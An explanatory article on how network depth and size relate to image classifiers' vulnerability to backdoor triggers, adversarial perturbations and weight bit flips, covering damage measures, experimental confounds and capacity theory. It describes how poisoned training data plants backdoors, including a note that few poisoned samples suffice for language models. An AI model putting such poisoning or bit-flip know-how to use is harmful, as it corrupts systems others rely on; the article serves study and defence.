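# Network depth, parameter count and the robustness of image classifiers to perturbations and backdoor triggers

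## The question, the three kinds of disturbance and how damage is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, an animal or a kind of traffic sign. Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label with a very large number of simple multiplications and additions. Designers have made these networks deeper and larger to improve accuracy. The networks also fail in ways that people do not. A sticker on a road sign, a change in pixel values too small to see, or one altered bit in a computer's memory can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

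Does making an image classifier deeper or larger make it easier to disrupt? To answer this, an experiment has to separate depth from size, because a network can be deep without being large. "Disrupted" also means something slightly different for a sticker, a pixel shift and an altered bit, because each reaches the network by a different route.

### Layers, weights and size

A network works in steps, or layers. The picture enters as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer computes a new list from the one before, and the last list holds one score per class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. In the notation of Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, layer $i$ computes

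$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the incoming list, $w_i$ is a table of weights, $b_i$ is a list of offsets (biases), and $\phi$ is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the new list is the output of one neuron. A weight sets how strongly one incoming number raises or lowers a neuron's output.

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the picture, and a grid of neurons shares one small set of weights, called a filter. One filter might respond to horizontal edges, another to a patch of yellow. The grid of outputs from a single filter is called a channel.

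In training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on labeled images, compares its outputs with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. The weights then stay fixed, and developers measure accuracy on test images not used in training.

Four words describe a network's size:

- Depth is the number of layers with weights that a signal passes through from image to output.
- Width is the number of neurons or channels in a layer.
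- Parameter count is the total number of weights, which depth and width set together.
- Capacity is how many different patterns the network can learn.

The handwritten-digit network of Gu and colleagues has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, followed by two layers of 512 and 10 neurons in which each neuron takes input from every output of the previous layer. Its depth is therefore four. The layers hold 400, 12,800, 262,144 and 5,120 weights, for a total of 280,464, excluding a few hundred biases. Doubling the width of every layer but the last nearly quadruples the total to about 1.1 million, because the two middle layers, which hold most of the weights, then have twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Adding one layer of 512 neurons instead would add 262,144 weights, which nearly doubles the total.

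Among well-known networks, greater depth does not always mean more parameters. *Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) lists VGG 19 with 19 layers and 143.7 million parameters, and MobileNet V2 with 53 layers and 3.5 million. Within the VGG family, going from 11 layers to 19 adds only 8% to the parameter count. A finding about "bigger" networks may therefore be about either depth or parameter count.

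Capacity is harder to measure because it can't be read directly from a network's design, so researchers approximate it with the parameter count or sometimes the number of neurons. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a study of backdoors in four standard networks, show one way this approximation can mislead. They started with pretrained networks and, in three of the four, froze nearly everything except the last layer. A network trained this way may have a hundred million parameters, but only a small fraction of them can change during training.

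### Three ways to disturb a classifier

A network with weights $\theta$ gives an image $x$ the label $f(x;\theta)$. An attacker or an accident can change the training data that produced $\theta$, the image $x$, or $\theta$ itself.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a network assign images with a certain mark, called the trigger, to a class chosen by an attacker, without changing how it classifies other images. The attacker plants it by poisoning the training data. One trigger Gu and colleagues used was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They pasted it onto training pictures of stop signs, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the mixture. When they photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it on it, the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the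 trigger and the attacker's label, so 500 such images in a training set of 50,000 make a rate of 1%.

This attacker has to alter the training data and later add the trigger to a test image. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Attackers can also plant a backdoor through malicious training code or by editing the weights directly, but data poisoning is the most common method.

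Changing the image at test time requires no access to the training. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to cause an error. In the example that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) and many other reviews reprint, a picture of a panda becomes, for the network, a gibbon, while a person sees the same panda. It comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They add to the image $x$ a perturbation $\eta$ with

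$$\tilde{x} = x + \eta, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. Their $\epsilon$ for the panda was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The harm comes from the choice of direction for each pixel. Random noise of the same size often has almost no effect, because its pushes on a neuron tend to cancel out.

A weight perturbation alters the stored network and leaves the images unchanged. It may be random, as with a memory fault, or deliberate. Computers commonly store a weight as 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of 0.15625, or $1.25 \times 2^{-3}$. Flipping a bit in the middle of the fraction changes this value by less than one part in ten thousand. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes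 it to $1.25 \times 2^{125}$, a number with 38 digits.

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, illustrate the effect of such a change inside a network by reversing the sign of one large weight in a filter that detects horizontal edges. This drastically changes the filter's output, which every later layer depends on. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes how to physically cause flips of this general kind in a graphics card's memory by accessing certain rows so rapidly that bits in nearby rows change.

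### Confusion and obedience

A backdoor trigger and an adversarial perturbation both change the test image, but the trigger's effect depends largely on how the network was trained. Gu and colleagues tested two traffic-sign networks on signs bearing the same yellow square. One network was trained on clean data, and the other on poisoned data in which signs with the square had randomly selected wrong labels. The square reduced the clean network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored network's from 86.4% to 1.3%.

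The network without the backdoor had not learned to associate the square with any label. An arbitrary patch that a network never saw in training can still make it misclassify some signs, but not according to an attacker's plan. The backdoored network had learned from its training data to assign the attacker's chosen label to signs with the square, and it did so almost every time.

An attacker can also design a patch against a network that has no backdoor. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a sticker that made a network classify a photograph of a banana as a toaster with 99% confidence, although no training image had contained the sticker. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in the same way, worked poorly. A patch from outside the training data can therefore work if it is fitted to the network. Brown and colleagues held the weights fixed and searched for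 a pattern to suit them, so their sticker counts as a change to the image, though a large and visible one. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks almost any pattern and training fits the weights to it.

What counts as a bad result depends on the kind of disturbance. Gu and colleagues point out that neural networks are meant to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially. When a backdoor works, the network has learned its training data well, including the part that an attacker supplied. A network with a low backdoor success rate may be robust in some useful sense, or it may just have learned poorly. An adversarial perturbation causes a wrong label that the network was never trained to give, which is an error by any standard. With a weight perturbation, the network being run is no longer the one that training produced.

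### Measuring the damage

The invented example used for all the measures has 1,000 test images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is "speed limit". A network trained on clean data labels 920 of the images correctly, including 92 of the speed-limit signs. A second network of the same design, trained on poisoned data, labels 905 correctly when no trigger is present.

The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy on ordinary images that a network loses because of the backdoor:

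$$\text{clean accuracy drop} = A_{\text{honest}} - A_{\text{backdoored}} = 92.0\% - 90.5\% = 1.5 \text{ points}$$

An attacker wants it near zero, since a user who checks the network on clean images would otherwise notice something wrong.

The backdoor success rate is the share of triggered test images that land in the attacker's class. With $T(x)$ for the image $x$ plus trigger, and $t$ for the target class,

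$$\text{backdoor success rate} = \frac{\#\{x : y \ne t,\ f(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{x : y \ne t\}}$$

where $y$ is the true class. If 855 of the 900 triggered images from the other nine classes come out as "speed limit", the rate is 95%. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) uses this definition, which leaves out images that belong to the target class anyway.

The exclusion matters most when a backdoor fails. If the honest network puts 9 of the 900 triggered images in the target class by ordinary error, the rate is 1%. If all 1,000 images are counted, the 92 speed-limit signs that it labels correctly raise the rate to 10.1%. Abad and colleagues compute their rate over a fully triggered test set, so the rates of around 10% that they sometimes report on ten-class data probably mean that the backdoor had no effect.

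Even under the stricter definition, the measured rate is above zero when the training labels are clean, and it depends on the classes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) trained on clean labels and found that 0.1% of triggered trucks were classified as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs were classified as cats.

For changed images the basic measure is the induced error rate, the share of correctly classified images that become wrong after the perturbation:

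$$\text{induced error rate} = \frac{\#\{x : f(x) = y,\ f(\tilde{x}) \ne y\}}{\#\{x : f(x) = y\}}$$

If an attack spoils 368 of the honest network's 920 correct answers, the rate is 40%. Robust accuracy looks at the same event from the other side. It is the share of all test images that the network still labels correctly under the worst perturbation that an attack finds within a fixed size limit, here 552 out of 1,000, or 55.2%. Because an image that was wrong to begin with counts as a failure, the two measures are linked:

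$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{induced error rate})$$

Induced error rate and robust accuracy can still rank two networks in opposite orders. If a larger network classified 960 of 1,000 clean images correctly and the attack made it misclassify 400 of those, its induced error rate would be 41.7%, worse than the smaller network's 40%. Its robust accuracy would be 56.0%, better than the smaller network's 55.2%. Whether the larger network is "more disrupted" depends on whether its higher accuracy on clean images should count in its favour.

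Measured robust accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack, since a weak attack makes any network look robust. For that reason, *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark, uses a fixed ensemble of several attacks. The limit on perturbation size must be comparable too, which is difficult when networks take images of different resolutions. Robust accuracy is the usual measure for adversarial training, in which developers train a network on perturbed images to make it resist them.

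"Attack success rate" can mean the backdoor success rate, as it does for Abad and colleagues, or the induced error rate, as it does for Juraev and colleagues, who attacked 1,000 images that all their networks had classified correctly. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) gives a formula for each under the same name. The two rates can differ widely. The honest network correctly classifies 828 of the 900 images outside the target class. If the yellow square makes it misclassify 83 of those 828, and it assigns 9 of the 900 to the target class, the induced error rate is 10% and the backdoor success rate is 1%. "Robust accuracy" also has a second meaning in *BackdoorBench* (2024), where it is the share of triggered images that still receive their original class.

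Damage from changed weights shows up as lost accuracy on ordinary images. For original weights $\theta$ and altered weights $\theta'$,

$$\text{absolute loss} = A(\theta) - A(\theta'), \qquad \text{relative loss} = \frac{A(\theta) - A(\theta')}{A(\theta)}$$

If a flipped bit reduces the clean network's correct answers from 920 out of 1,000 to 460, the absolute loss in accuracy is 46 percentage points and the relative loss is 50%. Hong and colleagues call the relative loss the relative accuracy drop, and Galil and colleagues call it accuracy reduction.

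The choice between absolute and relative accuracy loss can create a spurious effect of depth. In *GPUHammer*, one bit flip reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, which has eight layers, from 56.66% to 0.10% on a task with 1,000 classes, and that of ResNet50, which has fifty layers, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The deeper network lost 80 percentage points and the shallower one 57, but this is because ResNet50 started with higher accuracy. Both fell to the level of random guessing, a relative loss of more than 99%.

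Relative loss is also a biased measure when damage is mild. Hong and colleagues count a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowers the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. That threshold is 9.2 percentage points for a network with 92% accuracy but only 5 for one with 50%, so the weaker network reaches it with less damage.

The answer may differ for each of the three disturbances. A backdoor's success depends on how readily a network learns a rare pattern, an adversarial perturbation's effect on how sharply the output responds to the input, and a weight perturbation's effect on how much the output depends on a single stored number. Adding layers or channels could increase some of these and decrease others, so a result about triggers cannot replace a measurement on perturbed images or flipped bits.

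## What makes a comparison between small and large networks fair

If a 152-layer network proves easier to disrupt than an 8-layer one, depth is only one possible cause. The networks probably also differ in parameter count, design and training, and the experimenters may have accidentally given one of them a larger disturbance. A fair comparison holds these other factors fixed, which is difficult because some of them change automatically with depth.

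### Depth and parameter count are different variables

A convolutional layer with $F$ filters, each covering an $r \times r$ window of $C$ incoming channels, has

$$(r^2 C + 1)F$$

parameters: $r^2$ weights per incoming channel and one bias, for each filter. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) works this out for 64 filters of size 3 by 3 on a colour picture, which has three channels. The total is only 1,792, because each filter reuses its weights at every position. A fully connected layer, in which every neuron takes input from every incoming number, is far larger. With 512 neurons and a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, it has more than 1.57 million parameters. Both count as one layer.

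In a plain network of $L$ layers with 3 by 3 filters and $C$ channels throughout, the weights number

$$P = 9\,C^2 L$$

if we leave out the biases, the slightly different first layer and the final classifier. Doubling the depth therefore doubles $P$, and doubling the width quadruples it. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, built 40-layer networks at four widths, each double the last, and their parameter counts rose from 0.6 million to 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million.

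Networks of very different shape can therefore have the same number of weights:

$$16 \times 9 \times 64^2 = 589{,}824 = 4 \times 9 \times 128^2$$

Two networks can have the same number of weights but differ in other measures of size. Sixteen layers of 64 channels have as many weights as four layers of 128, but the deep network has 1,024 channels in all and the shallow one has 512. The deep network therefore has twice as many neurons on a grid of the same dimensions.

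Well-known networks show the same separation. The parameter counts and ImageNet accuracies below come from *Models and pre-trained weights*, part of the documentation for the PyTorch software library. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 61.1 million | 56.5% |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 143.7 million | 72.4% |
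| GoogLeNet | 22 | 6.6 million | 69.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 60.2 million | 78.3% or 82.3% |

ResNet-152 has 19 times as many layers as AlexNet and slightly fewer parameters. VGG-19 has the most parameters of the four, mainly because of a single layer. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a design whose first fully connected layer joins 25,088 inputs to 4,096 neurons, which takes 102.8 million weights. Every VGG network has this layer, so going from 11 layers to 19 changes the total little, even though it more than doubles the convolutional weights, from 9.2 to 20.0 million.

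The number of layers in a network depends on what counts as a layer. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, count 22 layers in GoogLeNet if only those with parameters are included, 27 if pooling layers (which shrink the grid and have no weights) are included too, and about 100 if every building block is. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built ResNets with shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. A signal can therefore skip most of the network, so the depth of a 152-layer ResNet is the length of its longest route.

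### What counts as the same disturbance

Take weight perturbations first. If every one of $p$ weights changes by an amount $d$, the total size of the change, measured as a Euclidean norm, is

$$\sqrt{d^2 + d^2 + \dots + d^2} = d\sqrt{p}$$

An experimenter can give two networks the same number of changed weights, the same fraction of changed weights, the same change per weight or the same total norm. For networks of different size, these are four different experiments:

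| What both networks share | Small network (1 million weights) | Large network (100 million weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changed weights | 0.01% of the weights | 0.0001% of the weights |
| 0.01% of weights changed | 100 weights | 10,000 weights |
| A change of 0.001 in every weight | total norm of 1 | total norm of 10 |
| A total norm of 1, spread evenly | 0.001 per weight | 0.0001 per weight |

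How a perturbation's size is measured can change which network appears more robust. Suppose a network with 1 million weights loses half its accuracy when 100 of them change, and a network with 100 million weights loses half when 1,000 change. The large network is ten times as robust by the number of weights changed, but ten times as fragile by the fraction changed, since it fails at 0.001% and the small one at 0.01%. Now suppose every weight changes, and the small network fails when each moves by 0.001 and the large one when each moves by 0.0003. The large network is more than three times as fragile by the change per weight, but three times as robust by the Euclidean norm of the whole change, which is 3 for the large network and 1 for the small one.

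The fair way to match changes across network sizes depends on what causes them. Changing a fixed number of weights suits deliberate bit flips, because each flip takes the attacker effort and, as some attacks on stored weights show, one can be enough. Changing a fixed fraction suits random memory faults, because a network with 100 times as many weights has about 100 times as many faults. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, limit how much each weight can change, with a separate limit for each layer. Under that rule, a deeper network can receive a larger total change because it has more layers to change. An absolute limit also doesn't account for the original size of the weights. Wider layers usually start training with smaller weights, to keep sums over more inputs in the same range, so a change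 of 0.001 is relatively larger for them.

Comparing networks with equal parameter counts avoids most of this trouble. In both of the 589,824-weight networks above, 100 changed weights are the same fraction of the total, and changing every weight by $d$ gives a change with norm $768d$. When parameter counts differ, it is safest to measure damage over a range of budgets and convert the results between measures. If the large network in the example failed after 50 changed weights, it would be more fragile by both number and fraction.

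Poisoned training data raises the same problem, with the size of the training set in place of the number of weights. Adding 250 poisoned images gives a poisoning rate of 0.5% in a training set of 50,000, but only 0.025% in a set of a million. Suppose a small network trained on 50,000 images learns the backdoor from 250 poisoned ones, and a large network trained on a million needs 500. The large network is twice as hard to poison by number of images but ten times as easy by poisoning rate, since it needs a rate of only 0.05% rather than 0.5%.

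Whether a comparison fixes the number or the percentage of poisoned samples matters because developers tend to train larger networks on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) criticises earlier work on language models for assuming a fixed percentage, and reports that a nearly constant number was enough across model sizes. For image classifiers, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, found that the size of the training set strongly affected success, enough to change which of two attacks did better. When the rate was fixed at 1%, so that the number of poisoned images grew with the training set, success showed no consistent trend. If both networks train on the same images, fixing the number also fixes the percentage, so the problem does not arise.

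When images are perturbed or carry a trigger, a fair comparison depends on their resolution. If each of $n$ pixel values can change by at most $\epsilon$, the whole perturbation can have a Euclidean norm of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values and a 224 by 224 one has 150,528, so the same limit per value allows a norm seven times as large in the larger image. A visible trigger of fixed size, however, covers a smaller share of a larger image. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers 0.9% of the smaller image and 0.02% of the larger one, and patch size correlated strongly with backdoor success in the poisoning benchmark.

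### What else changes with size

The architecture family is the most obvious confounding factor, since AlexNet and ResNet-152 differ in much more than depth. Kaiming He and colleagues measured the effect of design alone by training 18-layer and 34-layer networks on ImageNet, with and without shortcuts. The shortcuts have no weights, so the two versions at each depth had the same width and parameter count. The 34-layer network had a higher error than the 18-layer one without shortcuts (28.5% against 27.9%), but a lower error with them (25.0% against 27.9%).

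The deeper plain network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, its weights could have reproduced the 18-layer network, with the extra layers passing the signal through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. A deep network that trains this badly may also fail to learn a backdoor, which an experimenter could mistake for robustness.

Smaller design changes can matter too. By Juraev and colleagues' counts, batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable, adds 11,008 parameters to VGG-19's 143.7 million. It raises the accuracy of PyTorch's version from 72.4% to 74.2%.

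The training method often changes with size as well. The table lists two accuracies for ResNet-152 because it has two published sets of weights. ResNet-101 with the newer weights reaches 81.9%, which is higher than ResNet-152 with the older ones, so anyone who mixes the two releases could conclude that depth lowers accuracy. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) deliberately raised dropout, the share of neurons that training switches off at random, from 0.2 for the smallest network to 0.5 for the largest. Simonyan and Zisserman set out to vary only depth, but they initialized their deeper networks with layers from their trained 11-layer network.

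Image resolution can also increase with network size. Tan and Le enlarge their networks in steps that each roughly double the computation. Each step multiplies depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and the image's side length by 1.15, which increases the number of pixels by about 32%. A robustness trend across these networks could come from depth, width, resolution or dropout.

A study that compares small networks on one dataset with large ones on another varies the training data as well as the network size. CIFAR-10, a common choice for small networks, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. ImageNet has 1.28 million in 1,000 classes, so there are also many more wrong labels that a classifier could assign to a perturbed image.

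Several measures of damage depend on clean accuracy, which usually rises with network size. One remedy, used by Juraev and colleagues, is to attack only images that every network classifies correctly, so that all networks start from 100% accuracy. But this limits the test set to images that are easy enough for the weakest network, and the result may not hold for harder ones.

The choice of which layers to train also affects whether a comparison is fair. A frozen VGG network with a new last layer for ten classes has 40,960 trainable weights, whether it has 11 layers or 19. A difference in backdoor success between the 11-layer and 19-layer networks would depend on the features their frozen layers produce, and would be little evidence of their capacity to learn a backdoor from scratch.

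Each additional 3 by 3 layer also widens the area of the picture that can influence a neuron. Two layers cover 5 by 5 pixels, and three cover 7 by 7. Without pooling, the 16-layer network in the equal-parameter example covers 33 by 33 pixels, while the 4-layer network covers only 9 by 9. A neuron near the end of the deep network can therefore respond to both a trigger in one corner of a small picture and an object in another, whereas in the shallow network only the final classifier can combine the two.

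### An experiment that isolates depth

In the formula $P = 9C^2L$, fixing any two quantities fixes the third, so making an ordinary network deeper requires either more parameters or less width. An experimenter can increase depth in two series of networks, one at constant width and one at constant parameter count. If damage rises with depth in both, depth is the more likely cause, but neither series isolates its effect.

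Eigen, Rolfe and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Deep Architectures using a Recursive Convolutional Network*, added layers without adding parameters by making all the layers after the first share one set of weights. By their formula, such a network with 64 channels has 90,250 parameters whether the shared layer is applied once or eight times. If each of the eight applications had its own weights, the total would be 348,746. Eigen and colleagues used the method to study ordinary accuracy, which generally improved with more repetitions, although on CIFAR-10 the test error rose again at eight because of overfitting.

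The same design can test robustness. The experimenter trains networks with one, two, four and eight repetitions on the same images at the same resolution, with the same training method and all layers trainable. All the networks receive the same 250 poisoned images in the backdoor test and the same attack, with the same limit per pixel, in the perturbation test. Because clean accuracy will still vary somewhat, the experimenter reports it and compares the networks on images that all of them classify correctly. Each network needs many training runs, since chance differences between runs can look like an effect of depth. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* used 100 trials and criticised earlier poisoning studies for running very few.

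A second set of networks, in which the repeated layer has 1 by 1 filters, can control for the way the window widens with depth. Each repeat adds a step of computation without taking in any new part of the picture, so an effect of depth that persists in these networks cannot come from a wider window.

Weight perturbations need an extra precaution when layers share weights, because changing one stored weight disturbs every layer that uses it, up to eight at once. After training, the experimenter can give each layer its own copy of the weights and change a single copy. The number of stored weights then grows with depth again, and so does the difference between changing a fixed number of weights and changing a fixed fraction of them.

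Eigen and colleagues caution that networks with shared weights are unusual and may not behave like ordinary ones, so any result from them would need to be checked on a standard design. Two networks trained by Zagoruyko and Komodakis would suit this check. One has 40 layers and 35.7 million parameters, and the other has 28 wider layers and 36.5 million parameters. Their error rates on CIFAR-10 are 4.66% and 4.17%, respectively.

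## Why spare capacity could make a backdoor easier to learn

The usual case for thinking that larger networks are easier to backdoor runs as follows:

1. A backdoored network has to fit the ordinary task and one extra rule, the backdoor.
2. Larger networks have more room for extra rules.
3. So larger networks are easier to backdoor.

The two premises are roughly true, but they don't establish the conclusion. "Easier" presumably means that the attacker can succeed with fewer poisoned images or a fainter trigger. A network can have enough capacity to represent a rule and still fail to learn it from a few examples.

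A network does not always have to learn an extra rule to respond to a trigger. Some patterns, such as the toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues, push images into the target class without any poisoning. A network without enough capacity for both tasks may also learn the trigger anyway, in which case the backdoor would still work but accuracy on clean images would drop.

### Memorization capacity

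Manoj and Blum (2021) define spare capacity precisely in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, for classifiers with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of functions that a classifier can compute under some setting of its weights, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of ordinary images, and $h^*$ a function in $\mathcal{H}$ that labels every image correctly.

Some sets of images have zero probability under $\mathcal{D}$, such as street photographs with one particular yellow square. The label a classifier gives to such images has no effect on its ordinary accuracy, so Manoj and Blum call these sets irrelevant. Memorization capacity is the largest number of irrelevant sets that the classifier can label in any way at all while it still labels ordinary images correctly. In symbols, it is the largest $k$ for which there are non-empty sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with no image in common,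 such that for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ some function $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

For backdoors, the relevant sets consist of triggered images whose true class is not the attacker's target. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor attack exists if the memorization capacity for these sets is at least one, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero.

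The second result has a short proof. Suppose an attack can be made as accurate as the attacker likes. If triggered images made up 2% of ordinary images, a classifier that mislabeled nearly all of them would lose nearly 2 points of accuracy on ordinary images, and the attack would fail to preserve that accuracy. Triggered images must therefore have probability zero among ordinary ones. The classifier can then give them either label without losing accuracy on ordinary images, so its memorization capacity is at least one.

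The VC dimension is an older measure of capacity. It is the largest number of points to which the functions in $\mathcal{H}$ can give every combination of labels. Memorization capacity never exceeds it, because if the functions in $\mathcal{H}$ can label $k$ sets in every way, they can do the same for $k$ points, one from each set. Memorization capacity can be much smaller, though, because it measures only the capacity left over when the classifier must also label the ordinary images correctly.

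### A linear classifier with one spare weight

Manoj and Blum's main example is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. If the images have $d$ pixels but vary in only $s$ independent directions, the classifier's memorization capacity is at least $d - s$.

The smallest interesting case has three pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and the third is black in every ordinary picture. Here $d = 3$ and $s = 2$. Suppose that the correct label is the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, a score that always lies between $-1$ and $1$. The attacker's trigger raises the third pixel to 0.1. Now take the classifier

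$$\hat h(x) = \text{sign}(x_1 - x_2 + 20\,x_3)$$

On ordinary pictures $x_3$ is zero, so every label stays the same. On a triggered picture the last term adds 2, which outweighs any ordinary score. The picture $(0.2,\ 0.9,\ 0)$ has a score of $-0.7$ and the label $-1$. The trigger raises its score to $1.3$ and changes its label to $+1$. A weight of $-20$ would give every triggered picture the label $-1$ instead. The classifier can therefore label the triggered set either way, so its memorization capacity is at least one.

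This backdoor used a single weight. If simple triggers need similarly little capacity in real networks, even a small network has enough, and spare capacity wouldn't make the backdoor easier to learn.

Spare capacity also depends on the data. Manoj and Blum show that a linear classifier has a memorization capacity of zero when ordinary images fill a solid region of the space. If the third pixel varied freely, the classifier would still have three weights, but any nonzero weight on that pixel would mislabel some ordinary images close to the boundary between the classes. Adding a weight to a linear classifier also means adding a pixel to the images, so the $d - s$ result describes larger images with unused directions rather than the addition of layers or channels.

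In another example, the classifier grows while the data stay fixed. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct label changes sign $s$ times over that range, and the classifier's output can change sign up to $d$ times. Giving a single point the opposite label from its surroundings takes two sign changes, so the memorization capacity is at least $(d - s)/2$, rounded down. For a task that needs one sign change, raising $d$ from 5 to 9 raises this lower bound from two to four.

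A wider network can compute everything that a narrower one of the same design can, with its extra weights set to zero. A deeper network with shortcuts can also compute everything that a shallower one can, if its extra blocks output zero. For a given task, memorization capacity therefore never falls as a network grows in either of these ways, so the second premise holds in a weak form for neural networks.

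### From having room to learning the rule

Both theorems concern whether the capacity is at least one. A larger capacity of $k$ lets an attacker plant $k$ different triggers at once, but neither theorem shows that it makes any single trigger easier to plant.

Manoj and Blum do give a number of poisoned images that is enough. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

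where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered test images that may escape the backdoor and $\delta$ is the probability that the attack fails. The size of the clean training set does not appear, so the poisoning rate can be tiny if the clean set is large. The VC dimension does appear, and it makes the guarantee weaker for larger classifiers. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the formula gives about 290 images for a VC dimension of 10 and about 20,000 for a VC dimension of 1,000.

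Spare capacity can also work against the attacker. A classifier with plenty of it could memorize the poisoned images one by one without learning the trigger they share. It would then fit all the training data yet still label new triggered images correctly. More poisoned examples make this less likely.

The formula gives an amount that suffices, but the true minimum may be far lower, so it does not show that large networks are harder to backdoor. Manoj and Blum point out that VC dimension cannot explain how well neural networks generalise to new data. They also assume that the learner finds a function with the fewest possible training errors. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, as the high training error of He and colleagues' 34-layer plain network showed.

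A memorization capacity of zero also does not rule out every successful backdoor attack. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analysed data that follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and vary in every direction, so every triggered image is a possible ordinary image, though perhaps a very rare one. No backdoor exists here by Manoj and Blum's strict standard. Wang and colleagues use a looser one, under which the error on clean and triggered images must stay on the order of a clean classifier's error. They find that an attack succeeds once the squared length of the trigger exceeds some multiple of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training samples. The best trigger points in the direction in which ordinary data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along it works,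 as the third pixel did.

In their bounds, an attack's success depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger's direction and size, and the distribution of clean data. Network size does not appear, partly because they assume that the learner can fit poisoned data about as well as clean data. Their analysis therefore covers cases where capacity is no longer the constraint, and the trigger can still make a large difference in those cases. When they trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, increasing the pixel value of a 3 by 3 patch from 1 to 30 (out of 255) raised the backdoor success rate from 51% to 99%. They leave open how small the poisoning rate can become before an attack fails.

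### Backdoor learning curves

The theorems treat room as something a classifier has or lacks. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, instead measured how quickly a classifier picks up a backdoor as the poisoned samples gain influence. They choose the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \ell(x_i, y_i; w) \;+\; \beta \sum_j \ell(\hat x_j, \hat y_j; w) \;+\; \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

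Here $\ell$ is the loss, which measures the mismatch between output and label. The first sum runs over clean samples and the second over poisoned ones. At $\beta = 0$ the poisoned samples have no effect, and at $\beta = 1$ each counts as much as a clean one. The last term penalizes large weights, a common form of regularization, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The backdoor learning curve plots the loss $L$ on triggered test images against $\beta$. If it falls steeply near zero, the classifier learns the backdoor from slight exposure. Cinà and colleagues summarise this with the slope at the start of the curve, squeezed into the range from $-1$ to $1$:

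$$\text{slope} = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\Big|_{\beta = 0}\right)$$

The minus sign makes the value positive when learning is fast. The derivative depends on how far the best weights move when the poisoned samples gain a little influence, and on how much that movement lowers the loss on triggered images.

In the three-pixel classifier, clean pictures place no constraint on the third weight, so only the penalty holds it near zero. For the same pull from the poisoned samples, making $\lambda$ ten times as large cuts the weight's initial movement to a tenth. The backdoor also needed a weight of 20, while the ordinary task needed only 1 and $-1$, and a strong penalty discourages weights that large. A fainter trigger would need a still larger weight. Manoj and Blum prove a related limit for linear classifiers. If the weights may be no larger than the ordinary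 task requires, and the trigger moves an image by no more than the distance from the classes to their boundary, then with enough clean and poisoned samples, no setting of the weights fits them all with the required margin.

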